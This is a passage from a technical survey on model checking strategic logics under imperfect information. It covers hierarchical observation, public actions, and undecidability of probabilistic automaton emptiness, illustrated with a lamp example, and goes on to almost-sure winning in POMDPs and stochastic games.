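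*Decidability results for ATL with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2017) proves that ATL* model checking is decidable under hierarchical observation. Its algorithm evaluates nested formulas from the inside out, using a new proposition to mark the states where each inner formula is true. Each evaluation is a game between a ranked coalition and everyone else, which earlier methods can solve.

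*Hierarchical Information and the Synthesis of Distributed Strategies* (Berwanger, Mathew and van den Bogaard, 2015) explains how those methods work. The algorithm first solves the game as if the best-informed player made all the moves. It then goes down the ranking and discards the solutions that the less-informed players could not carry out with what they see. For n players the running time is a tower of n exponentials, and Gary Peterson and John Reif proved in 1979 that no algorithm can avoid this. Model checking is therefore nonelementary, which means that no tower of fixed height bounds its running time.

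This definition of a hierarchy can be relaxed. Berwanger and colleagues show that a player need not see what a lower-ranked player sees, as long as it can infer this from its own history. The ranking may also change during play, for instance when the players choose one player to receive certain signals. Both extensions carry over to ATL*. The ranking may even lapse temporarily, provided that it always returns and all the players can see the features of the state on which the goal depends. This last extension does not carry over to nested formulas, because the algorithm marks states with new propositions that some agents may be unable to see.

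The same idea works for richer questions. *Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information* (2020) shows that it is decidable whether a game with hierarchical information has a Nash equilibrium in deterministic strategies. *On Hyperproperty Verification, Quantifier Alternations, and Games under Partial Information* (2025) applies hierarchical games to hyperproperties, which are properties that relate several runs of a system, such as the requirement that a secret input never affects what outsiders see.

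### Actions that everyone can see

In poker, players hide their cards but bet in the open. *Verification of Multi-agent Systems with Imperfect Information and Public Actions* (Belardinelli, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2017) studies games of this kind, where agents may be unsure about the initial state but see every action. Bridge, Battleships and many auctions are other examples.

The tape game no longer works after this change, because partners who see when agent 3 ends the opening phase both know the exact place on the tape. More generally, two histories can look alike to an agent only if they contain the same actions in the same order, so they can differ only in their initial state. With k possible initial states, an agent can confuse at most k histories, however long the play lasts. A chain of reasoning about what others consider possible can therefore pass through at most k different histories.

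The algorithm reads the public sequence of actions and tracks which state the play would have reached from each initial state. It also records which of these possibilities each agent still cannot tell apart. Model checking ATL* with knowledge operators is 2EXPTIME-complete. Plain ATL* has the same complexity when agents see the whole state, so hidden information does not raise the complexity class in this setting. Belardinelli, Lomuscio and colleagues (2020) proved in *Verification of multi-agent systems with public actions against strategy logic* that model checking is also decidable for a version of Strategy Logic that can express Nash equilibria.

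### Partners who pool what they know

Partners may also share their observations. Dima, Enea and Guelev illustrate this with Alice and Bob, a married couple who receive their tasks when they arrive at work. Each gets a short task or a long one, but they never both get a long one. Afterwards, one must collect their child from the nursery and the other must do the shopping. The supermarket closes early, so whoever has the long task cannot shop.

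Suppose they cannot talk during the day. If Alice has the short task, Bob may have the long one, so Alice must plan to shop. For the same reason, Bob must plan to shop whenever he has the short task. But if both have short tasks, both go shopping and nobody collects the child, so no pair of separate strategies works for every assignment. If they can tell each other their tasks, they can succeed.

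Dima and colleagues represent the pooling as a virtual supervisor who receives all the members' observations and tells each member what to do, but passes on nothing else. In the tape game, the supervisor would see both p₁ and p₂ and know exactly where the play is. The coalition therefore behaves like a single agent, so an algorithm can track one list of possible states and solve a game at most exponentially larger than the original. Nested formulas take more computation because different coalitions pool different observations, and the algorithm must split the states again for each coalition. For the logic as a whole, Belardinelli and colleagues give the complexity as nonelementary.

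Model checking can be decidable even when partners don't share all their information. *Model Checking Strategic Abilities in Information-sharing Systems* (Belardinelli, Boureanu and colleagues, 2018) considers systems in which all members of a designated group see whatever an outsider tells one of them, but may start with different private information. Model checking is decidable for coalitions within this group, and their members need not be ranked by how much they know.

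A supervisor of this kind relies on communication never failing. In *Distributed LTL Synthesis under Arbitrary Message Adversaries*, Bollig, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) allow messages to be lost. Two processes send each other a message in every round, and at least one of the two messages arrives. Even though each message contains everything its sender has seen, it is undecidable whether the processes can guarantee a given goal.

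The reason is that a sender may not know whether its latest message arrived. In each round, only the first message arrives, only the second does, or both do, so there are 3ʳ possible patterns after r rounds. These patterns form a chain in which neighboring patterns look the same to one of the processes, much like the places on the tape. Bollig and colleagues use the chain to simulate a machine with counters instead of a tape. They represent the value c by marking a fraction 3⁻ᶜ of the patterns, and the counters can grow without limit because the chain does.

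They also show that, for restrictions on message loss that a finite automaton can describe, the problem is decidable if and only if the processes can repeatedly reach consensus, meaning agreement on a common value, within a bounded number of rounds. If both processes learn immediately which messages got through, they can reach consensus in a single round whenever at least one message arrives. For this case, Béatrice Bérard and colleagues had already shown in 2022 that the problem is decidable exactly when there is a limit on how many rounds in a row can pass without any message arriving.

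## One agent with full memory in a random world it cannot see

A single agent can keep track of a deterministic world by listing the states it might be in, and there are only finitely many such lists. In a random world, the agent must also track how likely each state is, and even a small model can produce infinitely many combinations of probabilities. This makes PATL model checking undecidable even for a single agent with no opponents.

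### A lamp in another room

Suppose a lamp in another room is initially off, and an agent who cannot see it has two buttons. Button 1 turns the lamp on with probability 1/2 if it is off, and does nothing if it is on. Button 0 turns the lamp off with probability 1/2 if it is on, and does nothing if it is off. If x is the probability that the lamp is on, pressing 0 changes x to x/2, and pressing 1 changes it to (1 + x)/2.

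| Button pressed | none | 1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 5/8 |
| x in binary | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.101 |

Each press puts its digit directly after the binary point and moves the older digits one place to the right. The sequence 1, 1, 0 gives 0.011, or 3/8. The lamp has only two states, but x records every press since the first 1, from latest to earliest.

The lamp is an example of a probabilistic finite automaton, a kind of machine that Michael Rabin introduced in 1963. Rote (2024), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable*, notes that Rabin credited this particular automaton to E. F. Moore. In general, a probabilistic finite automaton has finitely many states, some of which are accepting, and a finite alphabet. Each letter a has a matrix Mₐ, whose entry in row q and column q′ is the probability of moving from q to q′ when the automaton reads a.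 For the lamp, with "off" before "on" and "on" as the accepting state, the matrices are

M₀ = (1, 0; 1/2, 1/2) and M₁ = (1/2, 1/2; 0, 1).

If the row vector π gives the starting probabilities, and the column vector f has a 1 for each accepting state and a 0 for every other state, the automaton accepts the word a₁a₂…aₘ with probability π Mₐ₁ Mₐ₂ … Mₐₘ f.

Fijalkow (2017), in *Undecidability Results for Probabilistic Automata*, describes these automata as POMDPs in which the agent observes nothing. The letters are the agent's actions and a word is its plan. Since the agent learns nothing as it acts, it can do just as well by fixing the whole sequence in advance. As in turn-based games, randomising does not help. The threshold problem is therefore whether the automaton accepts some word with probability at least d. Computer scientists call this the emptiness problem because the question is whether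 the set of such words is empty.

### From matching words to a threshold

Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda proved in 1969 that the emptiness problem is undecidable. (Rote finds that later papers almost always credit Azaria Paz, whose 1971 book reproduces Nasu and Honda's proof.) The proof starts from Post's correspondence problem. Given a list of pairs of words, the problem is to decide whether some sequence of pairs, with repeats allowed, makes the first words joined together equal to the second words joined together. For example, the list (0, 01), (10, 0) has a solution, because using pair 1 and then pair 2 gives 0·10 = 010 and 01·0 = 010. No algorithm can decide this for every list, because a solution can spell out a halting run of a Turing machine. Turlough Neary showed that the problem is undecidable even for lists of five pairs.

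This version of the proof is by Hugo Gimbert and Youssouf Oualhadj (2010). It uses two unseen lamps, X and Y, and one button for each pair. Pressing the button for the pair (v, w) writes v in front of the digits of x and w in front of the digits of y. If v is 1101, for example, x changes to (13 + x)/16. The button does this by turning lamp X on with probability 13/16 if it is off, and leaving it on with probability 14/16 if it is on. The list of pairs has a solution if some sequence of presses makes x and y equal.

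Different words must produce different numbers, but 0.1 equals 0.10. Adding a 1 after every digit of every word prevents this problem, because no word then ends in 0. The two pairs in the example become (01, 0111) and (1101, 01).

The next step turns the equation x = y into a question about a threshold. Before the first press, a fair coin determines which lamp counts. If lamp X counts, the attempt succeeds when X is on at the end. If lamp Y counts, it succeeds when Y is off. The probability of success is

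p = x/2 + (1 − y)/2 = 1/2 + (x − y)/2,

which is 1/2 exactly when x = y. But p can also be greater than 1/2, so asking whether the agent can reach 1/2 would not be enough. The model therefore contains two independent copies of the whole arrangement, and each press acts on both. The agent wins if the first copy succeeds and the second fails, which has probability

p(1 − p) = 1/4 − (x − y)²/4.

This is never more than 1/4, and it reaches 1/4 exactly when x = y. Since the latest press comes first in x and y, the agent must press the buttons of a solution in reverse order:

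| Presses | x | y | p | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 2, then pair 1 | 29/64 | 29/64 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Pair 1, then pair 2 | 53/64 | 23/64 | 47/64 | about 0.195 |

An algorithm that could determine whether a blind agent can win with probability at least 1/4 would therefore solve Post's problem.

Before any press, x and y are both 0, so an agent that did nothing would win with probability 1/4, whatever the pairs were. A separate starting state, in which the agent loses if it stops, removes this false solution. Rote points out that Gimbert and Oualhadj overlooked the problem, and that Fijalkow's account follows them.

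The proof also needs a small change to handle winning with probability strictly above a threshold, since p(1 − p) never exceeds 1/4. After m presses, p(1 − p) is always a multiple of γᵐ/4, where γ is a small number that depends on the lengths of the words. The modified game runs as before with probability 1/2 and enters a bonus state with probability 1/8. Each press keeps the play in the bonus state with probability γ, and the agent wins if the play is still there at the end. The bonus adds γᵐ/8 to the winning probability. This lifts an exact solution above 1/8, but any other sequence stays at or below 1/8 because it was short by at least γᵐ/8. Fijalkow skips this step, using an argument that Rote shows to be invalid.

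The problem is undecidable even for small models. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton* (Rote, 2024) constructs an automaton with seven states and at most six letters for which this holds. The transition probabilities are fixed, and the only input is the probability of starting in each state. So even with complete knowledge of how such a system works, there is no general method for determining what a blind agent can achieve in it.

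### The theorem for PATL

In the lamp example, an agent that keeps pressing 1 will turn the lamp on at some point with probability 1. An automaton, however, accepts a word only if it is in an accepting state when the word ends. To express this in PATL, Huang, Su and Zhang (2012), in *Probabilistic Alternating-Time Temporal Logic of Incomplete Information and Synchronous Perfect Recall*, add an action that the agent can use to end the game. This action leads to *won* from an accepting state and to *lost* from any other, and the play then stays there. All states look alike to the agent, except that it notices when it has won. The formula

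⟨⟨a⟩⟩≥d F won

is then true exactly when the automaton accepts some word with probability at least d. Model checking is therefore undecidable for a single agent, even for a PATL formula with just one temporal operator.

"Synchronous perfect recall" means that the agent remembers one observation and one action of its own for every step, so it always knows how many steps have passed. In the automaton game, its memory is useful only for counting steps, because the observations give it no information until it has won. A blind agent without memory could only repeat the same action, or choose with the same probabilities, at every step. Because of this theorem, Belardinelli and colleagues restrict coalitions to memoryless strategies.

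Huang and colleagues use only subjective ability, defined differently from the worst-case notion in the two-door example. They weight the states the agent considers possible by their probabilities, given what the agent has observed. In one of their examples, the agent's best plan reaches its goal with probability 7/18. After the first step, the play may be in either of two states that look alike to the agent, and from there the same plan succeeds with probability 7/12, averaged over the two. The agent therefore cannot guarantee success with probability at least 1/2 at the start, but it can once it has observed that it is in one of those two states. For coalitions, they let the members pool what they know.

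These choices do not affect the undecidability result. It concerns only one agent, which knows the game's starting state, so objective and subjective ability coincide there.

### Approximate answers

The proof from Post's problem depends on whether the agent can reach a probability of exactly 1/4. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) showed in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* that approximating the best probability, for example to within 0.01, is undecidable too. According to *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (2026), no algorithm can determine whether the best probability of reaching a goal is above 2/3 or below 1/3, even if one of the two is certain to hold.

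Rote gives a stronger version, based on a 1989 proof by Anne Condon and Richard Lipton. For every ε > 0, no algorithm can distinguish the automata that accept some word with probability at least 1 − ε from those that accept every word with probability at most ε. Always guessing 1/2 for the supremum of an automaton's acceptance probabilities gives an error of at most 1/2, and Rote's version implies that no algorithm can guarantee a smaller error.

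Condon and Lipton's proof uses a machine with two counters, which can simulate any Turing machine. To win, the agent must write out a halting run of this machine, step by step. A finite automaton can check most of what the agent writes, but it cannot store the counters' values from one step to the next because they can grow without limit.

The automaton can, however, compare the number of a's with the number of b's by tossing coins. Suppose it reads i copies of the letter a followed by j copies of b. It tosses a red coin twice for each a, an orange coin twice for each b, and a blue coin and a green coin once each for every letter. A coin is lucky if it lands heads every time. The result is "different" if the red or orange coin is lucky and neither the blue nor the green coin is. It is "same" if the blue or green coin is lucky and neither the red nor the orange coin is. Otherwise, the test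 is undecided.

If i = j, the automaton tosses all four coins equally often, so "same" and "different" are equally likely. If i = 10 and j = 22, the red coin is lucky only if it lands heads 20 times in a row, while the blue and green coins must each land heads 32 times in a row, so "different" is at least 2,048 times as likely as "same". The automaton also tracks i − j modulo 12 and declares the numbers different whenever this is not 0, so the coin tosses only have to distinguish numbers that differ by at least 12.

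The automaton applies such a test to every pair of counter values it must compare. It declares the run correct if every test gives "same", and incorrect if every test gives "different". Usually neither happens, and the agent must write out the run again. The agent wins as soon as the automaton declares a run correct, but loses if the automaton declares ten runs incorrect first. If the machine halts, the agent can keep writing the true run, for which both verdicts are equally likely. The chance of ten "incorrect" verdicts before a "correct" one is then 1/1,024, so the agent can win with probability above 0.99. If the machine never halts, every run the agent writes contains an error, and the agent loses with probability at least 0.99.

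Rote estimates that the agent must write out a run of m steps about 5 · 4^(m²) times, which is about 8 × 10⁶⁰ times for a run of ten steps.

Fijalkow describes a simpler way of widening a gap, starting from the question of whether an automaton accepts some word with probability above 1/2. A fair coin first places the play on the left or the right, and the agent then feeds the same word to the automaton n times. A play on the left survives if the automaton accepts every time, and a play on the right survives if it rejects every time. If the play does not survive, the round starts again. The agent wins if the play survives on the left. If the automaton accepts a word with probability 0.6, survival on the left is 1.5ⁿ times as likely as survival on the right, or more than 3,000 times for n = 20. By increasing n, the agent can therefore bring its probability of winning as close to 1 as it likes.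 If the automaton accepts no word with probability above 1/2, the agent cannot win with probability above 1/2. It is therefore undecidable whether an agent can get arbitrarily close to probability 1, although an algorithm can determine whether some strategy reaches a goal with probability exactly 1.

### Time limits and discounting

These proofs all rely on plans of unlimited length. If the agent has only N steps, it has only finitely many deterministic plans, and an algorithm can calculate the probability of success for each, so the threshold problem is decidable.

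Planning for a limited number of steps can still take a long time. *POMDP solution* credits Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis with proving in 1987 that finding an optimal plan of this kind is PSPACE-complete. A nearly optimal plan may not be much easier to find. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2001) shows that, for several kinds of POMDP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a plan within a constant factor of the best one unless classes such as P and NP, or P and PSPACE, are equal.

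A time limit also makes model checking decidable. Huang and colleagues prove that model checking is in 2EXPTIME for a single agent if formulas may contain "next" but not "until", since the truth of such a formula depends only on a fixed number of steps. The result also holds for a fixed group whose members pool their observations. One application is a team searching an area for intruders, where each searcher is less likely to spot an intruder who is farther away. The formula ⟨⟨searchers⟩⟩≥d Xⁿ all-spotted means that the team has a strategy under which all intruders are in view after n steps with probability at least d. A planner can check this formula for different values of n and different teams to find the shortest search or the smallest team that suffices.

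Without a time limit, an algorithm can try longer and longer plans. If some plan succeeds with probability above d, the algorithm will eventually find it. But if no such plan exists, the search never ends, because a longer plan might always do better.

Discounting limits how much better a longer plan can be. Reaching the goal after k steps is worth only λᵏ, so everything after step N can add at most λᴺ. For λ = 0.99, this is less than 0.01 after 459 steps. Solving the problem for 459 steps therefore gives an answer within 0.01 of the best discounted value. When the agent collects a reward at every step, the corresponding bound is λᴺR/(1 − λ), where R is the size of the largest reward. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) uses this bound to show that an algorithm can approximate the value as closely as desired, even in models whose probabilities are not known exactly.

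Madani and colleagues proved that the exact threshold problem remains undecidable with discounting. As in games with simultaneous moves, an approximation cannot settle the question if the best value equals the threshold. *Uniform Value and Decidability in Ergodic Blind Stochastic Games* (2024) considers blind agents without discounting, in systems where the influence of the starting state fades over time. Here too, an algorithm can approximate the best long-run value, but no algorithm can always determine whether that value exceeds a threshold.

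Another option is to limit how badly the agent can lose track of the state. In a posterior-deterministic POMDP, the current state, the agent's action and its next observation together determine the next state, so the agent's set of possible states never grows. An algorithm can then approximate the best probability of reaching a goal. In a revealing POMDP, the agent learns the exact state from time to time. *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (2026) proves that approximating the best long-run average reward in these models is EXPTIME-complete.

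## Asking only for probability one

The agent with the unseen lamp had to track the exact probability that the lamp was on, and this made the threshold problem undecidable. An agent that only has to succeed with probability 1 can ignore these numbers. It needs only its belief support, which is the set of states that have positive probability given what it has done and observed. Belief supports correspond to the lists of possible states that an agent keeps in a deterministic world, so there are again only finitely many of them.

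An agent's overall chance of winning is the average of its chances from each state it might be in, weighted by how likely each state is. This average is 1 only if every one of those chances is 1, so a strategy that wins with probability 1 still does so if the weights change, as long as no new state becomes possible. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020) states this as a lemma. For the same reason, definitions of subjective ability that weight the possible states agree with those that consider the worst one when the agent must win with probability 1.

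Winning with probability 1 is called almost-sure winning, and winning with probability above 0 is called positive winning. In PATL they are written ⟨⟨a⟩⟩≥1 ψ and ⟨⟨a⟩⟩>0 ψ.

### Playing on sets of states

The following algorithm finds every belief support from which a single agent can almost surely reach a goal, assuming the agent notices when it gets there.

1. Start with all belief supports as candidates.
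2. In a candidate S, allow an action only if every support that could result from it is still a candidate.
3. Remove S if it contains a state from which no run of allowed actions and lucky outcomes leads to the goal.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

From any support that remains, the agent can win by choosing at random among the allowed actions. Whatever the true state, it then reaches the goal within N steps with probability at least ε, for some fixed N and ε > 0. The probability of still missing the goal after kN steps is at most (1 − ε)ᵏ, which tends to 0 as k grows. Conversely, *Optimal Cost Almost-sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2014) proves that a strategy is not almost-sure winning if it ever gives positive probability to an action that is not allowed.

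This version of the lamp example has four states: *off*, *on*, *won* and *lost*. The only button, button 1, turns an unlit lamp on with probability 1/2. The agent can also stop, which wins if the lamp is on and loses if it is off. This time there is a gap under the door, and after each press that leaves the lamp on, the agent sees a glimmer with probability 1/10.

| Belief support | After pressing | After stopping |
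|---|---|---|
| {*off*} | {*on*} with a glimmer, {*off*, *on*} without | {*lost*} |
| {*off*, *on*} | {*on*} with a glimmer, {*off*, *on*} without | {*won*} or {*lost*} |
| {*on*} | {*on*} | {*won*} |

The first round removes only {*lost*}. The next round rules out stopping in {*off*} or {*off*, *on*}, because it might lead to {*lost*}. But the agent can still press, see a glimmer and then stop, so the algorithm removes neither support and halts. The agent wins with probability 1 by pressing until it sees a glimmer, which takes 11 presses on average. It would still win with probability 1 if the glimmer had probability 1/1,000, though the wait would be longer.

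Without the gap, pressing in {*off*} or {*off*, *on*} always leads to {*off*, *on*}. Once stopping is ruled out, the agent cannot win from either support, so the algorithm removes both. An agent that presses n times and then stops wins with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so it can get arbitrarily close to 1 but never reach it. This is limit-sure winning, which *Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness* (2026) applies to teams. It is undecidable for a single agent in a POMDP, as the previous section showed.

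Step 3 has to check every state in the support. Suppose the lamp might be broken, in which case it never lights. While the agent is unsure, a glimmer always seems possible at the next press. Treating the supports as the states of an MDP would therefore imply that a glimmer eventually appears with probability 1. This is false if the lamp is broken, so step 3 removes the support.

*Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2009) gives a four-state example where the same shortcut is wrong in the other direction. The play moves at random to one of two states that look alike. One is safe forever, and the other eventually leads to danger. In the MDP of supports, danger always remains possible and so arrives with probability 1, although the real play stays safe with positive probability.

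### What it costs

The algorithm takes exponential time because there may be exponentially many supports. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that the problem is EXPTIME-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists. They begin with games without chance, in which the agent sees only part of the state and an opponent picks the next state. Deciding whether the agent can win such a game is EXPTIME-hard even when every play must end within a known number of steps. They then replace the opponent's choices with uniformly random ones. If the opponent could have beaten the agent's strategy, the same moves now occur with positive probability, so the strategy does not win with probability 1.

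The strategies can also require a lot of memory. In another construction by Chatterjee and colleagues, the agent enters one of several loops without seeing which. Suppose there are six loops, with 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 states. At each step the play returns to the start with probability 1/2, and the agent can see when it does. Each loop has its own action, which is fatal only in the last state of that loop. There is also an exit action, which is fatal everywhere except in a last state. After j steps from the start, the agent is safe if it chooses the action of a loop whose length does not divide j. Such a loop exists until step 30,030, the first multiple of all six lengths, when only the exit action is safe. The model has 43 states, but the agent needs at least 30,030 memory states to stay safe, even if it may randomise.

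### Goals that must recur

PATL* adds goals about the long run, such as GF p (p is true infinitely often) and FG p (p is true at every step from some point on). These are known as Büchi and coBüchi goals. For one agent with perfect recall in a POMDP, the results collected by Chatterjee and colleagues are:

| Goal | Probability above 0 | Probability 1 |
|---|---|---|
| F p | NLOGSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
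| G p | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| GF p | undecidable | EXPTIME-complete |
| FG p | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable |

NLOGSPACE is a class within P. The entry is so low because an agent that chooses all its actions at random has a positive chance of following any path to the goal. Until and release goals reduce to the first two rows. An algorithm can therefore decide every PATL formula with a single strategic operator for one agent in a POMDP, if the threshold is "above 0" or "at least 1". The same is not true of PATL*, because it allows the goals GF p and FG p.

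The two undecidable entries come from work by Christel Baier, Nathalie Bertrand and Marcus Größer, summarised in their *Probabilistic Automata over Infinite Words* (2009). A probabilistic Büchi automaton reads an infinite word, and a run is accepting if it visits an accepting state infinitely often. The word is again the plan of a blind agent. No algorithm can determine whether such an automaton accepts some word with positive probability, whether it accepts every word with positive probability, or whether two automata accept the same words in this sense.

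One of their automata shows why exact probabilities matter again. In terms of the lamp, each press now fails with probability λ, and the agent cannot see any glimmer. The agent must use the lamp over and over. Each use turns it off, and trying to use it while it is off loses the game. If the agent presses kᵢ times before the i-th use, it keeps going forever with probability

(1 − λᵏ¹)(1 − λᵏ²)(1 − λᵏ³)…

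If the agent presses the same number of times before every use, this product is 0, so it must press more and more times before later uses. Suppose it presses twice before the first use, four times before each of the next two, six times before each of the next four, and so on. It then succeeds forever with probability about 0.58 if λ = 1/2, but with probability 0 if λ = 3/4, even though the two models have the same possible transitions and belief supports.

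Undecidability follows if we replace the lamp with an arbitrary probabilistic automaton that restarts after each use. The agent can succeed forever with positive probability exactly when it can bring its chance of success in a single attempt arbitrarily close to 1, and no algorithm can determine that. Baier and colleagues prove this differently, from a variant of the emptiness problem. The other undecidable entry follows from the question of whether an automaton accepts every word with positive probability. An automaton accepts a word with probability 0 exactly when, with probability 1, its run on that word eventually stops visiting accepting states.

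By contrast, an agent can visit p infinitely often with probability 1 whenever it can almost surely reach a new goal, added to the model so that every state where p is true has a small chance of leading there. The algorithm for reachability then applies. For blind agents, *The Decidability Frontier for Probabilistic Automata on Infinite Words* (2011) reports that the two decidable entries for recurring goals drop from EXPTIME-complete to PSPACE-complete.

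### States that reveal themselves

In the undecidable cases, the agent's uncertainty can build up without limit. *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) studies two kinds of revealing POMDP, in which this cannot happen. A POMDP is strongly revealing if every possible move to a new state has some chance of producing a signal that identifies that state. It is weakly revealing if, whatever the agent does, it will work out the exact state infinitely often with probability 1.

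Deciding whether an agent can almost surely achieve a parity goal in a strongly revealing POMDP is EXPTIME-complete. For these POMDPs, it is enough to solve an MDP whose states are the belief supports, where each support gets the largest priority among its states. This decides ⟨⟨a⟩⟩≥1 for both GF p and FG p. An arbitrary PATL* goal requires first building a parity automaton that reads the play. The result carries over if the agent can see the truth of every proposition in the goal, because it then knows what the automaton has read. Otherwise, a signal may reveal the state of the model without revealing the state of the automaton.

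The problem is harder for weakly revealing POMDPs. It is EXPTIME-complete if the parity goal uses only the numbers 0, 1 and 2, which covers GF p and FG p separately, but undecidable if the goal uses 1, 2 and 3. Such a goal can require the agent to succeed infinitely often but fail only finitely often. Even if the agent learns the state after every attempt, it may have to prepare longer and longer for the next, as with the lamp.

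Their example of a strongly revealing POMDP is a version of the tiger problem, a standard test case in which an agent must choose between two doors and one hides a tiger. The agent can listen first, and here listening occasionally gives away the tiger's position for certain. Belly and colleagues compared their algorithm with three deep reinforcement learning methods and could not get the learned strategies to match it. They trained these for only 10,000 steps with default settings, so the comparison says little about what longer training could achieve. (The usual episodic tiger problem has no such giveaway, but according to *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* it is one of the posterior-deterministic POMDPs described earlier.)

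Revelations are also useful for studying POMDPs that lack them. Belly and colleagues suggest first letting the agent see everything, which makes the problem solvable in polynomial time. If the agent cannot win almost surely even then, it cannot do so in the original POMDP. Otherwise, one can add a small chance of revelation to every move and run the exponential algorithm. A negative answer also holds for the original POMDP, but a positive answer may not.

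*Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) covers probabilities below 1 as well. It gives an exponential-time algorithm that approximates, to any chosen precision, the best probability of achieving a parity goal in a strongly revealing POMDP. It also proves that some strategy attains this best probability, so an agent that can get arbitrarily close to 1 can reach 1. For PATL, the approximation decides whether ⟨⟨a⟩⟩≥d F p holds, unless d equals the best probability or is too close to it to tell them apart.

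### An opponent on the other side

Bertrand, Genest and Gimbert (2008), in *Determinacy and Decidability of Reachability Games with Partial Observation on Both Sides*, add an opponent. Player 1 wants to reach a target and player 2 wants to prevent this. Both move at once, and each sees only its own actions and private signals. They prove that exactly one of three things is true:

- player 1 can reach the target with probability 1;
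- player 2 can keep the play away from the target with certainty;
- each player has a strategy that gives it a positive chance of winning, whatever the other does.

The game between the host and the contestant is of the last kind, since either can toss a coin and win half the time. If the contestant could try again after each wrong guess, and the host placed the prize again each time, the contestant would win with probability 1.

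To find where player 2 is certain to win, the algorithm starts with all belief supports of player 2 that contain no target state. It repeatedly discards those in which every action might lead outside the remaining collection. This takes exponential time. From any support not in the final collection, player 1 has a positive chance of reaching a target state if it chooses all its actions at random.

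Almost-sure winning is harder. Player 1 must never let its support include a state from which player 2 is certain to win. Avoiding these supports may cut others off from the target, so player 1 must avoid those too, and so on. The algorithm of Bertrand and colleagues, like that of Dima and colleagues, tracks the states in which the goal might still be unmet. It takes doubly exponential time. Player 2 may have to keep track of what player 1 might believe. According to *Qualitative Determinacy and Decidability of Stochastic Games with Signals*, the memory players need ranges from none to doubly exponential, and the bounds are tight. The same paper proves that if player 1 cannot almost surely visit the target infinitely often, player 2 has a strategy with a positive chance of making the visits stop.

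The games for PATL are a special case of these, in which the opponents see everything. Almost-sure reachability is then EXPTIME-complete instead of 2EXPTIME-complete, and positive reachability is P-complete. These results make it possible to decide PATL formulas with one strategic operator for a single agent against any opponents, at thresholds "above 0" and "at least 1". If the real opponents see less, a positive answer remains valid, but the agent may be able to force the goal even when the answer is negative.

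Revelations help less in games. Belly and colleagues prove that it is undecidable whether player 1 can almost surely achieve FG p, even if every move has a chance of revealing the state.

### When the belief support is not enough

The reachability algorithms above allow the agent to randomise. Chatterjee and Doyen (2011), in *Partial-Observation Stochastic Games*, show that belief supports are not enough for agents that must act deterministically. In a version of the two-door example, an opponent has hidden the prize behind one of the doors. That door opens with probability 1/2 on each pull, and the other never opens. After a failed pull, the agent still considers both places possible, so its belief support has not changed. A deterministic agent that remembers only this support will pull the same door forever, and the prize may be behind the other. Alternating between the doors wins with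 probability 1, but the agent must remember which one it pulled last.

Chatterjee and Doyen solve this by adding a second set of the possible states that have not yet had a chance of reaching the goal. At first it is {*left*, *right*}. Pulling the left door removes *left*, and pulling the right door then removes *right*. Once the set is empty, it refills with all the states in the support. The agent wins almost surely if it can make the set empty infinitely often. A model with n states has at most 3ⁿ such pairs of sets, and the problem is EXPTIME-complete when the opponent sees everything.

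If the agent sees everything and the opponent does not, the agent can win from more states, but its deterministic strategies may need nonelementary memory. The same lower bound applies when both players have limited views and the agent randomises through an outside device without learning which action the device chose. Vincent Gripon and Olivier Serre had claimed that belief supports were sufficient in that case, but Chatterjee and Doyen show that they are not. Deterministic strategies matter in practice because many controllers have no true source of randomness. The journal version of *Partial-Observation Stochastic Games* notes that a pseudorandom generator is effectively deterministic against an all-powerful opponent.

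### Several agents with different views

All these results are for games with one player on each side, so they cover a coalition only if its members pool their observations and randomise together.

Asking only for probability 1 does not restore decidability when coalition members have different views. Replacing the opponent in the tape game with a coin proves that ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩≥1 G ok is undecidable for partners with perfect recall. The one-agent version is EXPTIME-complete.

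Hierarchical observation still helps with safety goals. A play that violates a safety goal does so after finitely many steps, so a strategy that allows such a play fails with positive probability. Staying safe with probability 1 is therefore the same as staying safe on every possible play, and chance can be treated as another opponent. It follows that ⟨⟨C⟩⟩≥1 G p is decidable by the earlier results for ranked coalitions in games without chance. This argument does not extend to reaching a goal, since an agent may reach it with probability 1 and still miss it on some possible play.

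## A hiring committee: agents without memory who follow fixed rules

Taking away memory makes the problem decidable at any probability for partners who see different things, whereas asking only for probability 1 did not. In *Strategic Abilities of Forgetful Agents in Stochastic Environments*, Belardinelli and colleagues study coalitions whose members use deterministic memoryless strategies, which are fixed rules that turn what a member sees now into one action. The opponents may remember everything, see everything and randomise.

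The example is a committee that interviews candidates one at a time and must decide on each before knowing who comes next. Every voter votes yes or no. The committee follows the vote if it is unanimous, and otherwise the decision is random. Voters know which candidates they like, but not which ones the others like.

Suppose there are two voters, and a split vote selects the candidate with probability 0.4. The probability of selection is then:

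| | Voter 2 votes yes | Voter 2 votes no |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 votes yes | 1 | 0.4 |
| Voter 1 votes no | 0.4 | 0 |

Voter 1 alone can force selection with probability 0.4 by voting yes, or rejection with probability 0.6 by voting no. Both voters together can force either result with certainty.

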